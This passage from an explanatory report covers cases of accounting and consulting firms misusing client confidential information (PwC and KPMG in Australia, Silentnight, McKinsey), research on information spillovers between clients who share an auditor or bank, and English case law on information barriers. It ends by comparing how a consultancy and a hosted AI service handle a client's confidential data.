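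The accountants may have been trying to protect their other clients who used Consolidata. A payroll company typically receives its customers' wage money before it pays their staff, so those clients could have lost money if Consolidata failed. But the accountants knew about the trouble only through their work for Consolidata, and good intentions didn't entitle them to use that knowledge.

### Using confidential information to win clients

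#### PwC Australia

From 2013, the Australian Treasury consulted outside specialists in confidence about new laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies. One was Peter Collins, a partner who led international tax at PwC Australia. According to *PwC* (2023), a report by the Australian Senate's Finance and Public Administration References Committee, he signed a confidentiality agreement with the Treasury on 11 December 2013 and two more in April 2016 and February 2018. He also took part in confidential consultations for the Board of Taxation, which advises the government.

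The most important of the new laws, the Multinational Anti-Avoidance Law, took effect on 1 January 2016 and targeted complex structures that companies used to avoid Australian tax. Many of the companies it would affect were current or prospective PwC clients, and they had an interest in learning early what the law would cover.

Collins passed what he learned to PwC partners and staff in Australia and abroad. The Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates Australian tax advisers, found that some of them disclosed it to clients or potential clients. It also found internal messages indicating that Collins knew his colleagues would use the information to attract new business. The first stage of this work, known as Project North America, earned PwC at least A$2.5 million. According to a column in the NZ Herald, 14 American technology companies got a head start in preparing for the law, and PwC staff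 in Singapore, the Netherlands and the United States worked on the project.

The tax commissioner estimated that the schemes put A$180 million of tax a year at risk. The tax office noticed within months of the law taking effect that companies were trying to get around it, and it challenged the schemes, so the estimate doesn't mean that Australia lost that much.

In April 2015, when the breaches were already under way, Collins and Tom Seymour, then PwC Australia's head of tax, gave evidence to another Senate committee about corporate tax avoidance. Seymour said he would be shocked if anyone at the firm was breaking the law.

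PwC's account became less defensive over time. In January 2023, it acknowledged that Collins had not complied with the agreements and that it should have had procedures to manage the conflict, according to The Irish Times' *Former PwC partner banned for two years in Australia for leaking information* (2023). In March, Seymour, by then chief executive, called the affair a "perception issue". After the Senate published 144 pages of redacted emails in May, his acting successor apologised for the firm's betrayal of trust.

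In June 2023, PwC gave the Senate committee the names of 63 current and former partners and staff who had received at least one email containing confidential information about the law. PwC argued that most had done nothing wrong, because the email went to two large distribution lists and did not say that anyone had disclosed the information in breach of confidence. It identified only four people it believed were involved in a breach.

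In the same answers, PwC acknowledged that one company had received confidential tax office information about the law, but it removed the company's name from the public version. Reuters reported the following month that PwC had told Google the law's start date in advance. PwC maintained that its clients had done nothing wrong. A start date reveals much less than a draft law, but it lets a company know how long it has to reorganise. The public emails don't establish exactly what each client received, because so much of the text is blacked out.

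International Tax Review's *PwC emails suggest tax leaks extend further than first thought* relays a newspaper report that at least one partner besides Collins had shared confidential information from the tax office. The information concerned talks about rules requiring multinationals to report their income and tax in each country.

The Senate committee went further and accused PwC of a deliberate cover-up lasting years. It pointed out that PwC had not reported the breach to the Tax Practitioners Board, which the committee believed the law required, and had claimed legal privilege over thousands of documents the tax office wanted. The committee cited a 2022 ruling that it said rejected privilege for more than half of about 15,500 documents, but the judge had examined a sample of 116 and rejected the claim in full for 61 of them. The case concerned advice to JBS, a meat company, so although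 it is good evidence that PwC claimed privilege too broadly, it is weaker evidence that PwC did so to hide what Collins had done.

The formal sanctions were mild. The Tax Practitioners Board cancelled Collins's registration as a tax agent and barred him from reapplying for two years. The Board found that PwC had not managed conflicts of interest adequately, and ordered the firm to train staff, keep better records of conflicts and report on its progress twice a year. Later in 2023, Australia's corporate regulator banned Collins from providing financial services for eight years.

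PwC suffered much more from the loss of trust. Seymour resigned in May 2023 after confirming that he had received some of the emails. In July, the firm named eight partners, including Seymour, and removed them for professional or governance failures, according to InDaily Queensland's *The world 'deserves the truth' behind PwC scandal* (2024). PwC also sold its government consulting business for A$1.

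By 2026, PwC could again compete for federal work, after the Department of Finance reviewed the firm's changes to its governance and culture in its *Examination of the ethical soundness of PricewaterhouseCoopers Australia* (2025). According to a press report republished by amediadragon (2025), the Tax Practitioners Board had completed ten investigations into the leaks by October 2025 and had begun new inquiries into PwC. Collins's two-year ban as a tax agent had ended by 2026, but his ban from financial services was still in force.

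#### KPMG Australia

In 2023, KPMG's Australian partners used a client's confidential papers to prepare a bid for another audit. The client was the property company Lendlease, which KPMG had audited for almost seventy years. In June and August, KPMG partners opened Lendlease board documents about audit proposals from two competitors, EY and PwC, according to People Matters' *What the KPMG Australia scandal reveals about leadership culture and corporate accountability*. In October, seven members of KPMG's audit business met to prepare a bid to audit Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks.

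Allens, a law firm hired by KPMG, found that someone had shown the Westpac team a Lendlease document with criteria for assessing auditors. Allens thought KPMG should not have shared the document and had probably breached its client terms and its own confidentiality policy. But Allens also concluded that the document was not particularly sensitive and had given KPMG no competitive advantage, according to Accounting Times' *KPMG legally advised that no further action was needed*.

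It is hard to establish whether KPMG gained anything, because nobody can know how the Westpac competition would have gone without the document. Such papers can help a bidder even when the two clients are in different industries, because they show how a large company's board compares auditors and what the competing firms offer.

On 24 March 2026, Senator Deborah O'Neill told the Senate about a whistleblower's allegations against KPMG, Accounting Times reported. The whistleblower also alleged that KPMG had used the Lendlease papers to bid for the audit of Dexus, another property company. A Department of Finance briefing lists Telstra and Macquarie Bank among the other companies in the allegations, but a company's presence on that list doesn't mean that anyone misused its information.

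KPMG Australia first reported that its investigations had not substantiated whistleblower allegations. On 29 May 2026, it admitted in *Investigation into whistleblower allegations* that those investigations had fallen short. Staff had improperly shared client documents within the firm, and investigators had recently found a separate incident. The chief executive and the head of audit resigned.

In June, KPMG's chairman, Martin Sheppard, told a parliamentary hearing that unredacted information about Optus, a telecoms company, had reached the KPMG team bidding to audit its rival Telstra. The information had passed "through an ethical divider", a barrier meant to stop it, according to Claims Journal's *PMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused* (2026). Deloitte won the Telstra audit.

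More evidence came out over the summer. Allens found evidence that KPMG's former chief operating officer had kept client information in a locker at the Sydney office, which she had denied. Brownlee (2026) reports in *KPMG discloses new evidence to regulators regarding whistleblower allegations* that KPMG accepted the finding. Santhebennur (2026) reports in *How the KPMG inquiry tested surprising photo evidence* that another former partner had photographed confidential documents and played this down at a hearing in August.

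KPMG fined three senior audit partners over the Lendlease papers and later disciplined seven staff, according to The GRC Report's *KPMG Australia Finds Confidential Client Information Was Misused, Sanctions Seven Staff*. Sheppard announced in June that he would leave. Stockopedia's *Scandal-hit KPMG Australia will not bid for new federal work until end-September* reports that Lendlease dropped KPMG as its auditor. Colliander's *KPMG:s globala chefsjurist lämnar* (2026) reports that the bank ANZ ended a 57-year relationship with KPMG in the autumn.

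In its *Updated Action Plan* (2026), published on 9 October, KPMG Australia accepted the findings of a government-commissioned review and agreed to keep the pause on federal work in place under revised conditions. It had also introduced a new confidentiality policy, but Allens had already found that the staff who shared the document had probably breached the existing one.

### Acting for both sides

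#### KPMG and Silentnight

In 2010, the private equity firm HIG wanted to buy Silentnight without taking on its pension scheme. If Silentnight became insolvent, the scheme might pass to the Pension Protection Fund, which protects members of British company pension schemes when an employer fails. HIG could then buy the business without the pension debts, and scheme members and the companies that pay a levy to the fund would bear the cost.

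David Costley-Wood, who led KPMG's restructuring team in Manchester, advised or assisted both Silentnight and HIG between August 2010 and January 2011. A disciplinary tribunal found that he helped with a strategy to drive Silentnight into or close to insolvency. According to *Sanctions against KPMG and former partner in relation to Silentnight* (2021), published by Britain's accounting regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, he also knew throughout how valuable HIG could be to KPMG as a client.

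KPMG denied that it had advised HIG. It argued that any help had Silentnight's approval and followed market practice. In its view, Silentnight was bound to fail and HIG was the only realistic buyer, so the two companies had the same interests. The tribunal rejected this and found that KPMG had acted against its client's interests in fundamental respects.

The case did not establish that Costley-Wood leaked Silentnight's secrets to HIG. The Financial Reporting Council's *Report of the Disciplinary Tribunal* identifies integrity and objectivity as the relevant principles, although the accountants' code also covers confidentiality. An adviser who helps a buyer plan a takeover may well use what he knows about the target, but nobody in this complaint accused KPMG of breaching confidentiality.

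The tribunal did find that Costley-Wood had dishonestly advanced or supported untrue, misleading or incomplete explanations of Silentnight's difficulties to the company, its pension trustees, the Pension Protection Fund and the Pensions Regulator. He did this to help HIG free Silentnight from its pension liability as cheaply as possible.

Silentnight entered administration, a British insolvency procedure, in May 2011 after a company related to HIG demanded repayment of its working capital loan. HIG then bought the business. The tribunal fined KPMG £13 million and ordered it to pay about £2.75 million in costs. It fined Costley-Wood £500,000 and excluded him from his professional body for 13 years. It did not uphold one further allegation, and it made no findings against HIG.

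#### Fund of Funds and Arthur Andersen

An auditor can also harm one client by keeping another client's secrets. In the late 1960s, Arthur Andersen audited both Fund of Funds, an investment fund, and King Resources, a company that sold stakes in oil, gas and mineral properties to the fund. King Resources had promised the fund terms as good as those it gave other customers. Andersen's staff knew from the King Resources audit that the company was charging the fund far more than its other customers, but they did not tell the fund.

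Andersen argued that it owed King Resources a duty of confidentiality. In 1981, a New York jury found Andersen liable anyway and awarded Fund of Funds about $80 million. The trial judge upheld the liability finding in 1982.

This verdict can be reconciled with the one in Consolidata, although Alexander Grant lost that case for giving other clients the kind of warning that Arthur Andersen withheld. Andersen could have asked King Resources for permission to tell the fund, or resigned from an audit if the company refused. It also had a more direct duty to the fund, because it was auditing the fund's purchases from King Resources. Alexander Grant's other clients had not hired it to check Consolidata's finances.

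#### McKinsey, the FDA and opioid makers

McKinsey advised Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, from 2004. From 2008 it also worked for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such drugs in the United States. In April 2022, staff of a House of Representatives committee reported that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and opioid makers on related topics, in some cases at the same time. McKinsey had also mentioned its FDA work when it sought business from Purdue.

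McKinsey replied that there was no conflict because its FDA projects dealt with organisation, administration and technology, not with decisions about particular drugs. The distinction has some merit, since a consultant who improves an agency's computer systems doesn't necessarily learn the agency's views on OxyContin. But a consultant who learns how the agency monitors drug safety could still use that knowledge to advise a manufacturer.

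In December 2024, McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to settle federal criminal and civil investigations into its work for Purdue Pharma. The criminal case was mainly about efforts to increase OxyContin sales. A former senior partner pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for destroying records about that work. In the civil case, the government also alleged that McKinsey had failed to tell the FDA about its conflict of interest.

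The evidence for shared staff is strong, but the government's claim about disclosure remained an allegation because the parties settled. Neither the House report nor the settlement established that confidential FDA information reached a drug maker, although the FDA had good reason to worry about a leak.

### Trading on client information

McKinsey also has an investment arm, MIO Partners, which manages money for its current and former partners and employees. In November 2021, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered MIO to pay an $18 million penalty. The SEC found that some McKinsey partners who oversaw MIO's investments had access to confidential information about companies in which MIO invested. Through their consulting work, they could learn about financial results, planned mergers or bankruptcy filings before investors did.

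The SEC penalised MIO because its policies did not do enough to prevent misuse. The order is good evidence of a weak information barrier, but the SEC did not find that MIO had traded on client secrets. MIO settled without admitting or denying the findings, and McKinsey had long maintained that MIO operated separately from the consulting business.

Anil Kumar, a senior partner at McKinsey, sold confidential information about the chipmaker AMD, a McKinsey client, to the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam. The information included AMD's 2006 plan to buy another chip company, ATI. Kumar pleaded guilty in 2010, testified against Rajaratnam and received probation.

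Another McKinsey partner, Puneet Dikshit, used client information to trade for himself. In 2021, he worked on Goldman Sachs's planned purchase of GreenSky, a company that arranges home improvement loans. Shortly before the deal was announced in September, he bought options that would rise in value with GreenSky's share price, and he made about $450,000. McKinsey dismissed him. He pleaded guilty that December and was later sentenced to two years in prison.

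Kumar and Dikshit misused client information for personal gain without their firm's knowledge. Collins sent emails to colleagues who could use them to earn money for PwC, and KPMG's staff used Lendlease's papers in a team meeting. A firm has more reason to look for misconduct like Kumar and Dikshit's, because it gets none of the profit and may lose the client.

### How the cases came out

Dikshit's scheme lasted only weeks because brokers keep records of trades, which investigators can compare with takeover announcements. Emails and meetings inside a firm also leave records, but outsiders rarely see them.

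| Case | When the misconduct or conflict began | How it came out | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC Australia | By April 2015 | A tax office inquiry into avoidance schemes | Almost eight years until the regulator's findings became widely known |
| KPMG Australia | June 2023 | A whistleblower inside the firm | Less than three years until a senator made the allegations public |
| Silentnight | August 2010 | A referral by the Pensions Regulator | Ten years until the tribunal hearing |
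| McKinsey and the FDA | By 2010 | Journalists and members of Congress | More than ten years until press reports in 2021 |
| Anil Kumar | About 2003 | A federal investigation that used wiretaps | About six years until his arrest |
| Puneet Dikshit | September 2021 | An investigation of his trades | About two months until his arrest |

The two American court cases began when the harmed clients sued. Consolidata could notice the effect quickly because its customers had received the warning. Fund of Funds had no such sign, and the jury reached its verdict more than a decade after the sales.

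In the PwC case, the tax office came across the leak while looking for companies that avoided the new law. It sent notices to the large accounting firms in late 2016 and found the first hints of the leak at the end of 2017. In March 2018 it gave selected documents to the federal police, but about a year later the two agencies jointly concluded that there was too little evidence for a formal investigation.

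The tax office referred Collins to the Tax Practitioners Board only in July 2020, and the board opened its investigation six months later. The results appeared on a public register in December 2022. In 2017 and 2018, tax officials asked the Treasury for copies of its confidentiality agreements and expressed general concern, but secrecy laws prevented them from sharing the details. Collins signed his third agreement in February 2018, after the tax office had found the first hints.

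The Australian Financial Review, a partner of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), reported the sanctions in January 2023. ICIJ's *Accounting giant PwC is in crisis mode* credits the newspaper with revealing why Collins lost his registration. Most of the consequences for PwC's leaders came after the Senate published the emails that May. The regulator already had those emails, so publishing them did more to force changes at the top of PwC than the original sanctions did.

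The KPMG whistleblower first raised the accusations internally in 2024. KPMG did not tell Lendlease about them until May 2025, when it said there was no issue. It corrected that statement in 2026, as The Nightly's *KPMG* reports. The former chief executive said at the June hearing that he had not told Optus about the complaint. Allens had advised that the whistleblower's disclosure did not qualify for legal protection because it had gone to the wrong recipient.

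Regulators had limited power to investigate faster. In *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Corporations and Financial Services, Ethics and Accountability* (2026), Sarah Court of Australia's corporate regulator explains that it can investigate individual auditors in a partnership like KPMG, but only for how they conduct an audit. That power doesn't easily cover showing one client's papers to a team that is bidding for work from another. The regulator had nevertheless opened two formal investigations, over the Lendlease and Optus information. Court adds that claims of legal privilege regularly delay such investigations, as they did when the tax office sought PwC's emails.

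Clients usually have little chance of discovering this kind of misuse themselves. Lendlease could not see what appeared on a screen in a KPMG meeting room, and the Treasury could not read PwC's internal email. Both depended on an insider or an investigator to discover it. The known cases are therefore probably only some of those that occurred, and nobody can tell from them how often advisers misuse client information.

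## How much information passes between clients who share an adviser

The known scandals can't show how much information advisers pass between clients, so researchers have tried to estimate it from clients' behaviour. If companies think a shared adviser might pass their secrets to a rival, they should be less likely to share one, especially when a leak would harm them most. If useful knowledge does pass between clients, companies with the same adviser should become more alike. Researchers call this transfer of knowledge an information spillover, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

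Simply comparing companies that share an adviser with companies that don't would be misleading. Two steelmakers may choose the same auditor because it knows the steel industry, and they might make similar investments no matter who audited them. Researchers therefore look for an outside event, such as the merger of two audit firms or the collapse of one, that makes companies start or stop sharing an adviser without having planned to. They then compare the change among the affected pairs of companies with the change among other pairs over the same period, so that a recession or new law that affects both groups equally cancels out.

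Nearly all of this research concerns auditors and investment banks, because companies that sell shares to the public have to name them in public documents. Companies rarely disclose which management consultants they hire, so researchers usually can't tell which companies share one.

### Whether rivals avoid sharing an adviser

In October 1989, the audit firms Ernst & Whinney and Arthur Young merged to form Ernst & Young, which then had both Coca-Cola and PepsiCo as clients. Within months the new firm gave up PepsiCo, apparently because Coca-Cola asked it to.

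Daniel Aobdia, an accounting researcher, tested whether other companies felt the same way, first in his dissertation, *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, then in a 2015 article. He examined that merger and two others between large audit firms, in 1989 and 1998, and focused on the three largest companies in each industry. Companies were more likely to change auditors if the merger would have left them sharing one with a rival. Reluctance to share an auditor was more evident in concentrated industries and among more secretive manufacturers.

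Aobdia also studied large tariff cuts, which left the auditors unchanged but exposed an industry to more foreign competition, so its companies had more to lose if a rival learned their plans. After such cuts, the likelihood that two rivals shared an auditor fell by about two percentage points from an average of 19%, or roughly a tenth. Aobdia found no general rise in auditor changes after the cuts, which makes it less likely that companies under pressure were simply looking for cheaper audits.

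He found the opposite effect in Texas, where rivals became about 5% more likely to share an auditor after the state became less willing to enforce non-compete agreements in the mid-1990s. These contracts stop staff from leaving for a rival. With weaker enforcement, employees could take more knowledge with them anyway, so using a separate auditor protected less of it.

Some US states have adopted a doctrine that lets a company stop former staff from joining a rival if they would inevitably use the company's secrets there. On average, rivals in those states remained just as likely to share an audit office, although the Texas result suggests they should have become more wary of sharing an auditor.

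Rivals may worry more about sharing an individual auditor than about sharing an audit office. *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners* (Kang, Lennox and Pandey, 2020) found that competitors were less likely to share an audit partner, the senior accountant responsible for the audit, when a leak would harm them more. The same concern did not deter them from sharing an audit office. When companies had little to fear from a leak, sharing a partner could bring lower fees and fewer accounting errors.

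This makes sense if clients trust an audit firm to keep two teams apart but don't expect one person to forget what she learned from a competitor. Rivals may also share a firm because they have to. If six large rivals all want one of the four largest audit firms, some must share, but they can still ask for different partners.

Companies are also careful about which investment banks they use. A bank that underwrites a share or bond issue learns about the company's product launches, expected cash flows and research before it sells the securities. *Sharing Underwriters with Rivals* (Asker and Ljungqvist, 2005) examined 5,272 share issues and 12,453 debt issues by large American companies between 1975 and 2003. When a merger left a bank serving large rivals, clients planning a share issue became more than 30 percentage points more likely to switch banks.

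This is stronger evidence than the pattern of who used which bank. Before the mid-1990s, about 95% of the banks that had underwritten shares for any of an industry's ten largest companies had done so for only one of them. That is weak evidence that companies avoided sharing a bank, because only two or three of the ten were typically issuing shares. If those companies had picked at random from ten banks, the figure would still have been between 90% and 95%.

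In their later article, *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets* (2010), Asker and Ljungqvist found that companies in the same industry avoided sharing a bank only if they competed for customers. This makes fear of leaks a more likely explanation than, say, a bank being too busy to serve two companies in the same industry. The wish to avoid sharing a bank also substantially affected how much companies invested.

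Companies seem less reluctant to share an auditor with a rival when the two have an investor in common. George Mason University's *The 'Big Three’ asset managers use auditor-sharing for portfolio management* (2026) describes research by Young Hoon Kim, who found that companies in the same industry were 4.2% more likely to use the same auditor if they had a common investor. After BlackRock bought Barclays Global Investors in 2009, companies that gained a common owner through the deal became 7.9% more likely to share an auditor with others in their industry. An investor that owns both companies loses less if one learns from the other. Kim, however, emphasises that such investors can press a shared auditor to do better work.

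All these results concern what clients fear. In their 2005 paper, Asker and Ljungqvist say they have no "smoking gun" to prove that fear of a leak explains the pattern, although they know of no other major explanation that fits all their findings. Even a well-founded fear doesn't show how often leaks happen, because a company may avoid a small risk if it can do so cheaply.

### Whether anything actually passes

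The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 forced all its clients to find new auditors. Aobdia compared how similar pairs of companies were in their spending on investment, research, advertising and administration in 2001 and 2003, after adjusting for differences such as size. If both companies in a pair had used Andersen, their spending became less alike after they left. He found some evidence that the effect was stronger among clients of the same local office.

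This is the change one would expect if sharing Andersen had made its clients more alike. The result held even when Aobdia excluded pairs in the same industry. A retailer has little use for a chemical company's secrets, so much of what passed between clients may have been general advice about running a company.

Former Andersen clients that moved to the same new auditor became less similar by about as much as those that chose different ones. Aobdia's explanation is that the move broke up the old teams and the personal links through which knowledge had passed. Something else about Andersen's collapse may instead have changed its clients' behaviour. Some of the earlier similarity may also have been in the clients' accounts rather than their decisions, if Andersen's offices had classified costs the same way for all their clients.

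Takeovers show more clearly who might benefit from a shared auditor. *Shared Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2013) examined 3,598 bids between 1985 and 2010. Buyers usually pay a premium over the target's share price, about 46% on average. When the same firm audited both companies, the premium was about 4.4 percentage points lower, which saved the buyer around $37 million on an average deal. The effect was about twice as large when both companies used the same local office of the audit firm.

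An audit firm has a reason to favour the buyer, because the takeover will normally end its work for the target while the buyer becomes a larger client. Some employees of large audit firms told the researchers that "we may be looser with information" when their own firm was on the other side. But a target normally lets a serious buyer inspect its books, and a buyer may find accounts easier to judge if its own auditor has checked them by the same methods. The lower premium could therefore have arisen without a breach of confidence. The effect was weaker after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited the other work auditors could do for their clients.

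Some companies may look for an adviser that knows a rival's business. Asker and Ljungqvist found that a bank became much more attractive to other large companies in an industry after it lost a client there, because it still knew a lot about the former client but was less likely to pass information to it. In *Do companies realize operational benefits from engaging a competitor's former auditor?*, Kleppe found that companies improved their operating performance after hiring an auditor that a competitor had recently dismissed, mainly through better margins rather than higher sales. This is consistent with the auditor bringing ideas for cutting costs, but a company that changes its auditor may also be cutting costs in other ways.

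Patents let researchers trace knowledge between companies, because each patent cites earlier ones. *Do Shared Auditors Facilitate Follow-on Innovation?* (Tian, Yan and Zuo, 2026) examined about 162,000 pairs of American companies between 2000 and 2018. Companies that used the same local audit office cited each other's patents 6.6% more often than comparable pairs. When Arthur Andersen's collapse led two companies to share an office for the first time, citations between them rose by 6.0%, but only after the new auditor had worked with them for a while. Sharing an audit firm but not a local office made much less difference.

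Patents are public, so the increase doesn't show that secrets passed between clients. Tian and colleagues think auditors help clients recognise which published inventions are worth building on. That is plausible and could be entirely proper. But an auditor may have learned that an invention is valuable from its owner's confidential sales forecasts. If she then tells another client that the patent is worth looking at, she has used confidential information even though she hasn't disclosed any figures.

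These studies are better evidence that clients worry about spillovers than that advisers leak secrets. Some useful knowledge probably passes between clients, but most of the measured effects are modest, such as a few per cent more citations. None of the researchers saw what an adviser told a client, so the studies can't show how much of the knowledge was confidential.

### Secrets and general expertise

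A consultant who tells a manufacturer what its competitor pays for steel has leaked a secret. If she tells the manufacturer that plants of its size usually buy steel on yearly contracts, she is using her expertise, even though she learned this from the same competitor and several others. Accountants also generally don't treat the broad knowledge and skill they gain on an engagement as confidential.

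Clients pay for expertise that advisers gain from working with other clients. A manufacturer wants a consultant who has seen other factories, because she will recognise a problem sooner and know which remedies have failed elsewhere. If advisers had to forget everything at the end of each job, their advice would be slower and worse. But the adviser also learns things from each client that she can tell the next one.

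Consultancies often sell this knowledge as "best practices", recommendations or benchmarks based on many clients' experience. They normally remove the clients' names first, but that may not be enough in a small industry. Suppose a consultancy reports that three manufacturers pay their electricians an average of €30 an hour. One of the three pays €34 and has seen another advertise jobs at €29, so it can work out that the third pays €27. The consultancy may believe that it shared only a benchmark.

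An adviser may not know whether she is using general industry knowledge or a client's confidential information. After five years in one industry, she may remember that a certain type of plant can run with 15% fewer supervisors but not which client's confidential report that came from. So a client that wants to protect a particular figure should identify it in the contract rather than rely on a general promise of confidentiality.

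### Why companies hire consultants despite the risk

The economist Mariagiovanna Baccara modelled this choice mathematically in *Outsourcing, Information Leakage and Consulting Firms* (2005, published in final form in 2007). In her model, each company can invest in technology that lowers its production costs. It also has a standard task, such as accounting or IT, which it can do itself or give to a specialised contractor. A contractor that does the task learns the company's technology, and may then reveal it to competitors by accident or sell it to them.

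The result depends on how well contractors can prevent accidental leaks. If they have no control over leaks, they can't sell the technology, and the market splits into technologically advanced companies that never outsource and others that always outsource and don't invest in technology. Baccara gives Apple in the 1980s and early 1990s as an example of the first group, because it protected its research and avoided outsourcing.

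If contractors have some control, they can charge for what they know. Companies with good technology then all choose the same contractor, to limit leaks they can't prevent altogether. If two contractors had the technology, they would undercut each other and more competitors would buy it. A single contractor charges more and sells to fewer competitors.

If contractors have full control, a company that didn't invest could get the technology only by buying it from a single contractor, which would charge as much as the technology was worth to the company, so companies would rather invest in their own. They all invest and outsource the task, and nobody sells any information.

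Baccara thinks management consulting fits the case of partial control because consultants spend months or years at a client's offices and change jobs often, sometimes to join a client, and their firms openly sell best practices. She also cites the almost 60% of the market that McKinsey and Booz Allen together held in 2001, but this is weaker evidence because clients could also have preferred those firms for their reputation.

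The model explains why hiring a consultant can be rational even for a company that expects some leakage. But it treats the sale of a client's technology as ordinary business. A real consultancy that sold a client's designs would face a lawsuit and might lose its other clients, so the model describes the trade in best practices better than the theft of secrets. Still, a contractor in the model would choose some leakage over full control, because full control leaves it with no information to sell. A client therefore can't assume that its consultancy wants the strictest possible barriers, although the consultancy's reputation gives it a reason to have good ones.

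The estimates for auditors and banks may be too low for consultants. An auditor mainly checks accounts, while a consultant may help plan the prices and plant closures that a competitor would most like to know about. Consultants' knowledge of other companies is also a larger part of what they sell. On the other hand, a company must have an auditor but can do without a consultant, or pay one not to work for its rivals. Without data on which companies hire which consultants, researchers can't tell which of these differences matters most.

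### When a court accepts an information barrier

*Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* is the leading English case on what a firm must do to keep one client's information from staff who work for another. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, decided it in 1998. Prince Jefri, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, had chaired the Brunei Investment Agency, which KPMG audited. Between 1996 and 1998, KPMG also helped the prince with a large private lawsuit. In all, 168 of its staff worked for him and learned what he owned, where he kept it and through which companies. Two months after this work ended, the agency asked KPMG to trace money that had left its funds, some of which seemed to have gone to the prince, and KPMG accepted without telling him.

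KPMG took considerable precautions. It chose staff who said they had no confidential information about the prince, gave them a separate room in another building and used separate computer servers. It deleted its electronic files on the prince's lawsuit, and its solicitors held the papers. The solicitors contacted 146 people who had worked for the prince, who all confirmed that they had not discussed confidential matters outside their team. The solicitors couldn't trace another 23, who had left the firm.

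The Lords stopped KPMG from continuing the investigation. Under their test, a former client has to show that the firm holds his confidential information, that he hasn't agreed to its disclosure, and that it may be relevant to work for someone whose interests may be opposed to his. The firm must then show that there is no real risk of the information reaching the people doing the new work. A "fanciful or theoretical" risk doesn't count, but *Conflicts of Duty with former Client*, a digest of the case, also quotes Lord Millett's qualification that the risk "need not be substantial". Taking all reasonable steps to protect the information isn't enough unless those steps are effective.

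KPMG failed this test mainly because it had set up the barrier for one job, inside a single department whose staff were used to working together and moved between projects. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) notes that the Lords accepted KPMG's extensive experience with such barriers and were not criticising it as an organisation. Lord Millett thought an effective barrier should be an established part of a firm's structure. Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999) reports that such a barrier could extend to separate dining areas, and that experts doubted whether a large firm's forensic accounting department could maintain one.

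The Lords put the burden on the firm partly because the client has little chance of proving a leak later. Lord Hope noted that it may be very hard to show how the information got out, who received it and what harm it did. Researchers who study spillovers have the same difficulty, as did the companies whose papers KPMG's Australian partners misused.

A firm can pass the test. In *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (England and Wales High Court, 1999), a small team at the accounting firm Robson Rhodes had been helping investors in the Lloyd's insurance market sue another accounting firm, Pannell Kerr Forster. The two firms then announced a merger. The investors argued that only an existing barrier could be good enough. Mr Justice Laddie disagreed and said the only question was "will the barriers work?"

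The judge let the merger go ahead but thought the firms' proposed barrier was too weak. He ordered that, until the lawsuits ended, the three remaining accountants from the team work in a different building from anyone involved in the disputed audits or in Pannell Kerr Forster's defence, and have no professional contact with them. He did not forbid social contact, because he considered the risk of a leak at a Christmas party fanciful. The order was practical because so few people held the information. A consultancy that moves hundreds of staff between competing clients would find such an order much harder to follow.

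A firm can't act for and against the same client at the same time without both clients' consent, even if the barrier between its teams is perfect. In Prince Jefri's case, Lord Hope based his reasons on the similarity between KPMG's litigation work and a solicitor's, and the injunction still allowed KPMG to audit the agency, so it is less clear that a court would apply such a strict test to a consultancy that reviews costs for two competing manufacturers. A manufacturer that wants separate teams in separate offices should therefore require them in the contract before it hands over its files.

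## How a hosted AI service compares with a consultancy

An information barrier works by separating people, but normally nobody at a hosted AI service reads the manufacturer's cost report when the consultant uploads it through a business plan.

### Point by point

The table assumes a business plan. A consumer plan that allows training would compare much less well.

| Question | Consultancy | Hosted AI service |
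|---|---|---|
| Who can understand and remember the material? | The project team, for years | Usually no person; the model doesn't learn from answering, but copies may stay in storage |
| Who gains from passing it on? | Partners who want new clients; individuals who trade on it | The provider gains little from one file, but could gain from thousands |
| How would it reach a rival? | A conversation, a sales pitch, a benchmark or a job change | A break-in, a software fault, a shared link or misuse of stored prompts |
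| How would the client find out? | Usually from an insider or an investigator | From the provider, a security researcher or sometimes its own logs |
| What sanction follows? | A lawsuit, lost clients and, in regulated professions, discipline | A lawsuit with capped damages, lost customers and possibly a regulator's penalty |
| How many clients does one failure expose? | Often one or a few, but many if a shared system fails | Possibly thousands |

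To misuse the cost report, someone has to know what it is worth and who would want it. The consultant knows both from her job. A dishonest employee at the provider would have to get past the access controls, pick the report out of an enormous number of prompts and then find a buyer. Picking it out may not stay difficult, because a thief can now use an AI model to search millions of stolen files for supplier prices.

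The incentives also differ. PwC's partners could use one government's confidential plans to win work. An AI provider would gain almost nothing by misusing one cost report, and could lose many business customers if the misuse came out. It would gain more by using all its customers' material to improve its models or decide which products to build.

Sanctions vary for both consultancies and AI providers. An Australian tax agent can lose his registration, as Peter Collins did, but a management consultant normally has no licence that could be revoked. Consultancies often cap their liability too, but if the cap is tied to fees, a client can claim more on a €300,000 project than on a €20,000 software subscription.

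### Whether trusting consultants is a reason to trust a provider

A company that gives its cost ledgers to consultants can seem inconsistent if it refuses to let an AI provider process them, and for business plans this argument has some force. The main providers' terms bar training on customers' material by default. A consultant will remember what she has read whatever her contract says, and her next project may be for a competitor. A model doesn't carry one customer's figures into another's project in this way. It may give both companies similar advice, but that advice comes from its general training and not from their files.

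Misconduct at consultancies doesn't make AI providers any safer. A company may have reasons to trust its consultancy that don't apply to an AI provider, such as ten years of good work, the right to choose who joins the team and a contract it negotiated itself. AI providers usually offer standard terms.

The argument works best when the AI service replaces the consultancy. If the manufacturer's own finance manager asks Claude to analyse the costs instead of hiring anyone, one outside recipient replaces another. If the consultant uses Claude for the same job, the material goes to two outside recipients, and the risk from the consultancy remains.

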